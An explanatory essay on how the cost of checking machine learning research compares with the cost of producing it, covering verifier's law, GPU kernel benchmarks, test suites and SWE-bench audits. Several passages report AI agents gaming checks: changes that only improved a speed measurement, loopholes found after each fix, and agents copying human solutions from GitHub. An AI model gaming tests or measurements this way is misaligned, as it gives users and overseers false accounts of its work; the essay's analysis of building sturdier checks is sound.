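# The cost of checking machine learning research compared with the cost of producing it

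## Generation cost, checking cost and the ratio between them

Machine learning research produces results such as faster code, better training settings, new training methods, and explanations of why existing methods work. Each result has to be produced and checked, often by the same person, and the two jobs can take very different amounts of time and computing. An engineer can time a faster kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) in seconds, even if it took days to write. A claim that one training method beats another takes a sentence to state but may take weeks of computing to confirm. AI models have greatly reduced the work of producing results, and how much that speeds up research as a whole depends on how the work of checking changes.

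Generation cost, G, is what it takes to produce one candidate, which is a proposed but unchecked piece of code, setting or claim. Checking cost, V, is what it takes to decide, to a stated confidence, whether one candidate is right. The checking ratio, r, is V divided by G, with both in the same unit.

The value of r can change greatly with the unit used to measure it. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that writes and runs code and works through a task in many steps, to rewrite a data-loading script. The engineer spends five minutes on the request, and the agent then works for twenty minutes and uses $4 of computing. To check the result, the engineer runs a ten-minute test that costs $0.50, then reads the new code for an hour. Measured in computing, r is about 0.13. In elapsed time it is 2.8 (70 minutes against 25), and in human attention it is 12. If the engineer's time is valued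 at $100 an hour, r in dollars is about 8.

Elapsed time is the hardest measure to convert to dollars. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments, gave each run a budget of 40 hours of work by an H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and 120 hours of elapsed time, and ended the run when either ran out. Forty GPU-hours of work takes 40 hours on one chip and five hours on eight chips, if the work divides evenly. Extra chips save much less time when each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before.

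### What one accepted result costs

Anyone who wants one right result usually has to pay for several wrong ones. If a share p of candidates is right and the attempts are independent, it takes 1/p candidates on average to get a right one. Each candidate costs G to produce and V to check, so one accepted result costs

(G + V) / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare language models, dividing the price of one attempt by its chance of success. This measure omits the cost of checking, which is reasonable for benchmark questions with an answer key but wrong for most research.

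Take G = $2 and p = 10%. With a check that costs $0.10, an accepted result costs $21. With a check that costs $200, it costs $2,020. Small changes to the inputs have very different effects in the two cases:

| | V = $0.10 | V = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (G = $2, p = 10%) | $21 | $2,020 |
| Generation at half the price | $11 | $2,010 |
| Checking at half the price | $20.50 | $1,020 |
| Twice as many candidates right | $10.50 | $1,010 |

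Cheaper generation nearly halves the cost per accepted result when a check costs $0.10 but barely changes it when a check costs $200. A better hit rate lowers it in both cases. Whether a cheap but careless producer saves money therefore depends on the checking cost, V. Suppose a careful producer charges $20 per candidate and is right half the time. With the $0.10 check, its accepted results cost about $40 each, so a producer that charges $2 and is right 10% of the time is the better buy. With the $200 check, the careful producer's accepted results cost $440 each, and switching to the $2 producer would more than quadruple that.

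*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery with AI, considers a fixed budget B that pays for B/(G + V) candidates, where G is the cost of generating a candidate and V is the cost of checking it. When V is far larger than G, which the paper calls the "verification-dominated regime", the rate of discovery depends on how many checks the budget can buy. *NOVA* also concludes that no universal formula exists for dividing a budget between generating and checking.

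All of this assumes a check that makes no mistakes, but real checks sometimes accept a wrong candidate, which is called a false acceptance. Out of 1,000 candidates at p = 10%, a check that passes every right one and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right results and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted results are wrong. A lower hit rate therefore means that each right result takes more checks to find, and that each check must be more accurate to keep the same share of accepted results right.

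V itself has two parts. Somebody may have to build the checker before anyone can use it, and that cost arises once. If C is the cost of building it, v the cost of each use and n the number of candidates that go through it, then

V = v + C/n

Suppose a set of tests costs $5,000 to write and $0.10 to run on each candidate. With 100 candidates, V is $50.10 and an accepted result costs $521, with G and p as before. With 50,000 candidates, V is $0.20 and an accepted result costs $22. A task can therefore look expensive to check because few people have tried it yet, which leaves the cost of writing the tests spread over few candidates.

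Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of up-front work that makes checking easier. An answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to grade, and a good set of test cases lets someone check a program without tracing it line by line. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps only a little in checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer may be a player who is not famous.

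AI can also do part of the checking counted in C. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that write their own test suite for a piece of software, then spend a very long time improving the software against it. The human contribution was one to two hours of written guidance, much of which Greenblatt reused on other tasks. A model that misunderstands the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. Greenblatt's remedies are to have several AIs write tests and to keep improving the tests throughout, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

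### From reading to full replication

Checkers have a range of methods, and they usually start with the cheap ones.

1. Reading. A reviewer goes through the code or the argument and looks for mistakes. This uses no computing, only attention. The effort grows with the length of the candidate, possibly faster than in proportion, as the cost model in *NOVA* allows.
2. Running tests. The checker runs the code on inputs for which the right output is known. It takes seconds or minutes, and it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.
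3. Measuring again. If the claim is a number, such as a speed or an accuracy, the checker repeats the measurement, because such numbers vary. A training run depends on its seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different result. Timing a program again is nearly free. Training a model again can cost as much as the first time.
4. Partial replication. The checker repeats some of the runs behind a claim, often at a smaller scale or with the authors' own code.
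5. Full replication. The checker rebuilds the method and repeats all the main experiments. In computing, this brings r to about 1 if the producer ran nothing else, and the rebuilding takes human time on top.

This is the typical order by total cost, but it does not hold in every unit of cost. Reading a program takes far more human attention than running existing tests, and for a long program it can be the largest cost.

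Cheap checks save money by keeping bad candidates away from expensive checks, even when they can't settle the question alone. In the earlier example, suppose a $1 test runs before the $200 check, passing every correct candidate and stopping 80% of the wrong ones. Only 28% of candidates then reach the $200 check, so the average cost per candidate falls from $202 to $59, and the cost per accepted result falls from $2,020 to $590.

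### The producer and the checker

The ratio r depends on who does the producing and checking as well as on the task. The best model in Sherburn's benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did better than the best attempts by human experts, at roughly one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. If a result costs $3,000 for a human to produce and $300 for anyone to check, r is 0.1 and checking is 9% of the total cost. If a model produces the same result at one thirtieth of the cost, G falls to $100 while V stays at $300, so r rises to 3 and checking becomes 75% of the total.

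A rising r means that most of the easy savings have been made, not that anything has gone wrong. The total cost has still fallen from $3,300 to $400, but another thirtyfold cut in G would only reduce it to about $303.

It is unclear whether r will keep rising. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that more computing and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and the scarcity of experts raise the cost of checking it. Some checks would then be possible but cost more than they are worth, and the paper expects economic pressure to lead people to use the work unchecked. *LLM verification* (2025) notes that language models have become better at both writing and refereeing papers, and may have improved more at refereeing, in which case r would fall. Neither piece settles which cost drops faster, and the answer probably differs between kinds of research,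 since an AI referee can't help with a check that consists of waiting for a training run.

### Verifier's law

Cheap checking also makes AI better at the task in question. Wei, an AI researcher, turned this into what he called "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model makes many attempts and a score on each attempt strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Without a check there is no score. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

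1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The outcome of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Only two of the five, speed and running in parallel, concern the size of V. Agreement and low noise concern whether the check establishes anything. For example, skimming an essay and giving it a mark has a very low V but establishes very little.

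According to Wei, checking is easier than producing for some tasks but not for others. A Sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

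As evidence for the law, Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check. But Wei also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. Past benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, and they cannot show how AI would have done on such tasks. A better illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that makes and checks large numbers of guesses. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one is the kind of problem it handles, and this problem meets all five conditions. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

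Greenblatt's trials suggest that cheap checking is not enough for agents to do large amounts of useful work. On two very large software projects that were easy and cheap to check, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On a research task that was just as easy and cheap to check, improving something experts had already optimized heavily, they made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of human work. They had few good ideas and were poor at choosing which ones to pursue, and getting a score quickly helped little with either problem. These are one person's trials on a handful of tasks, and the estimates of human time are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

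Greenblatt also makes a useful distinction within Wei's category, between tasks the model can check itself and tasks that only its trainers can score, during training. A model that can check its own work benefits a second time, because after training it can keep finding and fixing its mistakes until the budget runs out. Greenblatt thinks the step down from the first kind of task to the second is much larger than the next step, to tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

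### Whether checking is easier in general

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), disputes the view many people hold that checking is easier than producing. He traces this view to the P versus NP question in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that for some of these problems no computer can find the solutions quickly. Wentworth objects that people selected these problems because their solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general.

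His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish running. Writing such a program is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

Commenters criticized the example in several ways, and their best criticisms apply directly to research. One is that a person who claims that a program halts should supply a proof, and a checker who cannot follow the proof should send the program back. The same applies to semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but confirming that the product is a semiprime may require factoring it, which can be practically impossible. The producer knows the two primes and can supply them. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes the same approach for prime numbers and some optimization problems,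 where a large computer does the heavy computation once and produces a certificate that a much smaller one can check.

Another commenter made the point more formally. For a fixed question, checking need never be harder than answering, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and work out the question alone. Something like this should hold in machine learning wherever a checker can redo the producer's work and compare the results. If r is well above 1 in these cases, the producer usually hasn't done the work that would justify the claim. For example, a person may run a new method once, get a good number and announce an improvement, when the claim may need twenty runs to support it.

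Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when it has to cover every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for an input that will fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. His opponent answered that nobody expects authors to avoid every error either. To delegate work, a person needs only a decent chance of catching a bad result. If there is a flaw, someone else (perhaps another AI) can point it out, and confirming it is then usually quick.

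That holds for single flaws, but another commenter pointed out that a person can keep finding and fixing flaws forever without knowing that none remain. Both sides seem right about their own question, since one example is often enough to show that something is wrong, but there is no such shortcut for showing that nothing is. Most claims in machine learning research involve both questions. One failing input shows that code has a bug, but showing that a method is better requires assurance that no unfair comparison, lucky seed or leak of test data accounts for the difference.

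In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds the stronger view that checking is generally easy in some sense. That is a claim about V, while "easier than producing" is a claim about r, and for expensive research r can be low even when V is high. For example, a result that cost $10 million to produce and $100,000 to check has an r of 0.01, but most university groups still could not afford to check it.

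### Expensive to check, or hard to check for other reasons

In debates about AI and research, the label "hard to verify" often covers both claims that are expensive to check and claims that more money would not help to check. A claim that needs a hundred training runs is of the first kind, since everybody knows which runs would settle it. Cheaper chips or a richer laboratory would lower V without any change to the claim. There is good reason to expect AI to take over work of the first kind sooner than work of the second.

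Some claims are slow to check. A forecast cannot be checked until its date, and the value of a research strategy may only become clear after six months of following it. A checker who waits will eventually get the answer and can even train a model on it, but each round of feedback requires a similar wait.

For other tasks, there is no agreed answer to wait for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is separate from Sherburn's similarly named benchmark, tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No experiment settles that, so the benchmark uses the judgement of experienced researchers as its standard. They scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they held with strong confidence. Even so, human researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the 92 remaining comparisons.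 Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Hiring more researchers would make the average opinion more stable, but it would still be an opinion, and the comparisons that the filter removed were presumably harder.

A measurement can also be cheap and quick but irrelevant. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two questions in AI research. The first is whether a gain in a small experiment survives in a large one. This is expensive to find out, but a large run gives the answer, so AI can learn to predict it. The second is whether the measured number reflects what people actually want from the model. There is no such test for this, partly because a model can learn to score well without being any better. The post assumes that AI's judgement improves six times faster on the first question than on the second. That rate is an input to the post's forecasting model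 and nobody has measured it, though the direction is plausible. For a claim of the second kind, a laboratory can spend any amount on repeating the measurement without learning whether the result is worth having.

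## Making a GPU kernel or training script run faster

A faster version of a program should produce the same output in less time, and a computer can measure both. This kind of work is usually easy to check, and AI models have made some of their largest measured gains in it.

A kernel does one numerical job on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, or combines several jobs so that the GPU moves less data around. Training a language model means calling a few kernels an enormous number of times, so a small saving in one of them adds up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimized kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide. Writing good kernels takes rare skill and a lot of time. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017, but FlashAttention,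 a fast kernel for its attention step, didn't come out until 2022. A version for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs followed two years after those chips went on sale.

### Checking a faster kernel

The check needs a reference, which is a slow version that the programmer already trusts. It then has four steps:

1. Run both versions on the same inputs, usually large arrays of random numbers.
2. Compare the outputs. GPUs round their arithmetic, so two correct kernels can differ in the last few digits, and the check has to allow a small difference (the tolerance).
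3. Time both versions many times on the same model of GPU, after a few warm-up runs, and make sure the GPU has finished its work before the clock stops.
4. Divide the old time by the new one. A result of 2 means that the new kernel is twice as fast.

A thousand timed runs of a 10-millisecond kernel take ten seconds, which costs less than a cent on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this check into a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives a model some code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and asks for a faster version. METR ran its own agents on a modified version of the benchmark and published a cost breakdown from which r can be calculated. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, running the kernels made up 27% of the cost and the language model the other 73%, so r was about 0.37. With o1, a much more expensive OpenAI model, running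 the kernels made up only 2.5%, so r was under 0.03, mainly because G was higher.

These ratios leave out the cost of building the check. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the whole project, including the agent, which comes to $16,000 at $100 an hour. The four models in METR's main comparison made roughly 200,000 attempts, so building the check cost at most about eight cents per attempt.

### What AI agents have achieved

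*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering tasks, one of which was to speed up a kernel. Everyone got a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score their progress. Nine experts tried the kernel task, with eight hours each. Agents using OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both found solutions that beat all nine experts' solutions. Across the seven tasks, most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting point, but this mattered little because each was easy to check and the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the humans did.

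METR's 2025 work on KernelBench shows how much the speedup depends on the number of attempts. In the original results, which cost less than $1 per problem, the best solutions from several models averaged a 1.05x speedup. METR took three of the same models, improved the instructions and the software around them, and let them make up to 300 attempts per problem. Each attempt started from either the reference code or an earlier attempt, chosen based on how fast the earlier attempts ran. The three models' best solutions averaged 1.81x, and adding the newer o3-mini raised the average to 2.01x. Performance was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts.

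METR also calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself after the program had run for 27 hours on an H100. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one only makes sense for programs that run far longer. Cheap generation and checking therefore make it worth optimizing small projects that nobody would have optimized before.

The benchmark was easier than professional work, though, because the starting code was plain PyTorch that no expert had tuned. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. By November 2026, agents were attempting much harder kernels. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), researchers asked an agent system called KernelSeek to write FlashAttention kernels for Hopper and for Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia GPUs, without using Nvidia's specialised libraries. KernelSeek started from slow but general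 kernels and had to at least match the standard version on average. The Blackwell code was about 10,200 lines long. Several of the decisive gains came from changes outside the kernels, such as removing a copying step that took about 38 microseconds per call.

Companies have also used agents on code that they run at scale. AlphaEvolve, the Google system from the discussion of verifier's law, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication, which made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about 5% of that time. The system thus sped up the training of the model it runs on, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out.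 AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

Meta reports in *KernelEvolve* (2025) that its system made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours.

The largest figures come from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Speedups multiply, so 52x is nearly as much as three successive gains of 4x (64x), and later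 gains are usually harder to find.

Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A production script that engineers have tuned for months may have room for a speedup of only a few per cent. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. Each success also means the next check takes less time. If the original script takes 52 minutes to run, a version 52 times as fast takes one minute to time.

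An employer might care more about how much sooner people get a result. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran a pilot study of this, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). They randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, code that trains an existing model further on new data. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8x.

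That 1.8x can't be compared with Anthropic's 52x, because it is a saving in researchers' time and the 52x is a saving in a script's running time. The 1.8x is also a comparison between two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. Still, randomly assigning people to the same task is a much better design than asking them how much time they think they saved, and it is practical here because the task is fixed and has an objective score that is easy to measure.

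### Where the check fails

A kernel can run fast on the test inputs and slowly on others, because its speed depends heavily on the shapes (dimensions) of the arrays it receives. METR's tests used fixed shapes. *Ask, Don't Equip* notes that speedups measured on only a few shapes shrink in production. The researchers therefore tested every scenario they wanted the kernel to handle, and the new code used the slow general kernel wherever the fast code did not apply. Meta's engineers tested one of their kernels across many configurations. None ran slower, and most ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Testing a hundred shapes costs a hundred times as much as testing one, but if one costs less than a cent, the total is still under a dollar.

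The reliability of a correctness test depends on the values in the input arrays as well as their shapes. METR removed 45 of the 250 KernelBench tasks it examined, some because every correct output lay within 0.01 of zero. That was within the benchmark's tolerance, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In other tasks the output barely depended on the input, so a program could have stored one answer and returned it every time. The benchmark's designers later repaired many of these tasks, according to *KernelBench v0.1* from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. They also added an option to draw random inputs from several distributions, because normally distributed inputs can miss numerical bugs.

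A loose tolerance can also hide errors that only matter in long training. Suppose a kernel's result is off by 0.00001 at every training step. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and over 100,000 steps they add up to about 0.003. If they always point in the same direction, they add up to 1. In either case, the kernel would easily pass a test that compares one output with a tolerance of 0.01. Training often corrects small errors, so these totals are pessimistic, but the only direct way to find out whether the errors matter is to train a model with the new kernel.

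METR acknowledges this limit. Its tasks covered only inference (running a finished model), while engineers in practice also look at whole-model performance and training stability. Checking these can make r much larger. If a kernel costs $10 to write and the training run that confirms it costs $1,000, r is 100. Engineers can lower the average cost of checking by first applying a tighter tolerance, then doing a short training run from the same seed, and saving the long run for a kernel they intend to use.

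Very short kernels are hard to time because the GPU can take much longer to launch them than to run them. Dozens of the easier KernelBench tasks ran in microseconds and had this problem, so the designers enlarged the inputs to make these tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. A task that only replaces negative numbers with zero went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97 milliseconds.

Searching through many candidates makes noise more misleading. Suppose 300 kernels are equally fast, and random variation in the timings has a standard deviation of 2%. The best of the 300 timings will look almost 6% faster than the true speed. Timing the winner again and using only the second measurement removes this error. An error of this size matters little for a 2x speedup, but it could account for all of a 5% gain on a kernel that experts had already tuned.

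GPUs of the same model also differ in speed, and they slow down when they get hot. Fulcrum, a research group, saw both effects in a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. The best solutions take about two seconds. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, letting the GPU rest for a minute before the timed part saved about 9 milliseconds, and selecting faster machines saved about 40.

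Some programs get a good time by skipping work or doing part of it outside the timed section. A search that rewards short times tends to find any gap between what the timer measures and what the user wants. In Fulcrum's contest, Fable 5's measured improvement on the best published solution was 22.0%. The researchers then audited the code, removed the changes that only affected the measurement, and ran it 200 times. The remaining improvement was 7.6%, which was still a new record but only about a third of the measured gain.

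A repaired check measures all the work that a user's run needs. Fulcrum's version includes each run's own preparation in the measurement and averages the results over many machines. A repaired kernel test gives the new kernel fresh inputs, keeps its memory separate from the reference answer, and waits for the GPU to finish all its work.

Another safeguard is to compare the result with what the hardware can do, which takes almost no work. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format that Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab uses in its example, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic, so it doesn't raise the minimum. Any kernel that appears to finish in less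 than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the multiplication.

The lab still recommends that people inspect every high-scoring kernel, because models find new loopholes after each fix. A separate benchmark, *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, lists a result only after an audit, and its organiser has disqualified several impressive-looking wins. Only the winning kernels need this inspection. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour reading the best of 300 attempts, the reading adds about 17 cents per attempt, which may still be more than the computing cost.

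### When one speed measurement takes hours

Timing a program is quick only when the program is short and its behaviour soon settles. A key-value store, which saves and looks up records for many users at once, has neither property. Its speed depends on the mix of reads and writes, the number of parallel threads and the amount of memory, and it has to warm up before measurements are meaningful. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research loop that designs such systems. Measuring one candidate across several thread counts took roughly four hours, so the loop ran for weeks.

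At four hours per candidate, three weeks of continuous measuring covers 126 candidates, and METR's 300 attempts per kernel would take 50 days. If an agent writes a candidate in half an hour, r is 8 in elapsed time. The measurements use no AI tokens, so the language model bill doesn't include them. Extra machines help only to a point because the agent uses each result to choose the next design. Zheng and colleagues expect better models to need fewer rounds but not to shorten each measurement.

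Correctness is harder to check here too. The researchers gave the loop $50 to build a fast key-value store, and it produced one that lost some updates, which the speed measurements did not reveal. In another experiment, the loop produced a fast and apparently sound design, and only manual inspection revealed a data race, an error that depends on the order in which threads reach the same memory. Comparing outputs with a reference does not rule out such errors, because the order of events changes from run to run and the number of possible orders is enormous.

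For correctness, Zheng and colleagues propose that the agents also supply a formal proof, which a computer can check and which covers every possible order of events. A search for counterexamples would come first, so that the agents don't waste effort trying to prove a faulty program correct. This moves much of the cost from V to G. In their early experiments, writing the proof used substantially more tokens than writing the program. They also mention an operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels) whose proof was 13 times as long as its code. The proof would only show that the store is correct, so somebody would still have to measure its speed.

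One proposal for saving measuring time is an AI critic that reads each candidate and discards those unlikely to be faster. Measuring a candidate takes four hours, so if 5% of candidates are real improvements, finding one without the critic takes 80 hours on average. A critic that discards 70% of the weak candidates and 10% of the good ones would cut that to about 29 hours. It isn't known whether language models can predict performance this well. How strict the critic should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Passing a weak candidate wastes four hours, but rejecting a good one may lose the best design of the search.

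A simulator can do a similar job. Google used one when AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, because it could not try every idea on the real machines. The simulator scored the candidates using past records of Google's workloads, and Google then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, measurements on the real machines confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, according to Google DeepMind. A simulator this accurate is expensive to build, but at Google's scale even a 0.7% gain can pay for it.

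## Writing code that is covered by tests

A kernel usually comes with a slow version that gives the right answer on any input. Most other code in machine learning research, such as a script that cleans a dataset or a program that scores a model's answers, has no such reference. Programmers instead choose some inputs, work out the right answers beforehand and write tests that compare these answers with the code's output. Checking a new version then takes seconds or minutes and almost no human attention.

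One task in a study of coding agents by METR (2025) was to write a function that extracts a section of text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The human author's suite has 26 tests. One takes the first three characters of "hello" and expects "hel". Others cover an empty text, a start position that comes after the end, positions counted backwards from the end, and a family emoji made of four smaller ones joined together. A function that splits the family emoji fails immediately, without anyone having to read the code.

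### Who pays for the tests

The programmer who makes a change normally writes the tests for it, and that time is part of C, the cost of building the check, in the formula V = v + C/n. At first n is small, because a new feature may go through only two or three drafts. If the tests take half an hour to write, at $100 an hour they add about $17 to the cost of checking each of three drafts. The tests then stay in the project and run on every later change to check that it hasn't broken anything. After a thousand changes, the cost of writing them is five cents per change. An agent working on a mature project can use the existing tests without adding to C, but they don't check its new feature.

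Agents can write the new tests too, and an easy way to catch many useless ones is to run them on the code as it was before the change. A test that passes there doesn't test the new behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the checks in a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition. The check doesn't catch tests that repeat an agent's misunderstanding of the task.

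Tests used to grade many different solutions to the same task cost far more. Open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks, which is more than $4,000 per task at $100 an hour. Cognition can spread that cost over every model it tests, with five attempts at each level of reasoning effort, but hardly anyone would pay that much to check one ordinary change.

### SWE-bench

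SWE-bench (2023) avoids most of this cost by reusing tests that open-source projects already had. Each problem starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of the project's own tests, which the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix, which shows whether the model solved the problem. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, which shows whether the model broke anything else. The model's code has to pass every test in both sets.

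Reused tests still need vetting, because developers wrote them to check one fix and they may reject other correct ones. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic notes that models went from scores in the low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own figures.

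OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, although the description covers only one.

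About 16% of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model given only the bug report should find it hard to score much above 84%. Memorization probably explains part of the gap between 84% and 95%. The projects are public, so their code ends up in training data, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tests from existing projects. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

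Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the main fault for only 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review. Missing tests are probably harder to notice than tests that reject good work, which produce failures that somebody can investigate.

Testing on private code makes it less likely that models have memorized the solutions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases licensed from companies. In September 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and they may be harder than SWE-bench's, but the gap is a reason not to read the 95% on SWE-bench as the share of real programming work that AI can do.

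### What tests leave out

A test suite can miss errors that seriously affect research. Suppose a program scores a model's answers, and its tests use only short answers. If the program cuts off long answers and marks them wrong, it will still pass every test. It will run without crashing and produce plausible scores that favour models with short answers, and a researcher may base a conclusion on them.

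Security is harder still to test, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. Tests of a login page usually confirm that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't. They may not include a username that contains a database command.

Other qualities don't affect the output. Lu and colleagues also grade whether a change touches only what it needs to, follows the project's conventions and is easy for other programmers to read. One of their tasks asked for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output won't reveal the difference. But if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning will go there.

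Code quality matters more the longer the code will be used. A researcher who plans to delete a plotting script next week loses little if it is messy. METR says documentation and formatting might matter less once AI does most of the maintenance, but considers this somewhat unlikely because tidy code helps any project that grows.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers of open-source projects weigh all of these qualities together when they decide which changes to accept, or "merge". Two METR studies have compared their standards with test results.

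The 2025 study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's changes, and none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had faulty documentation, three had formatting problems, and one implemented the core functionality incorrectly.

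METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a change up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original authors spent on the whole task. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code, and four changes is a very small sample.

Some agents also found the human author's finished change on GitHub, which hosts both projects. METR excluded those runs. A later version of FrontierCode scores runs that look up the solution unfairly as zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

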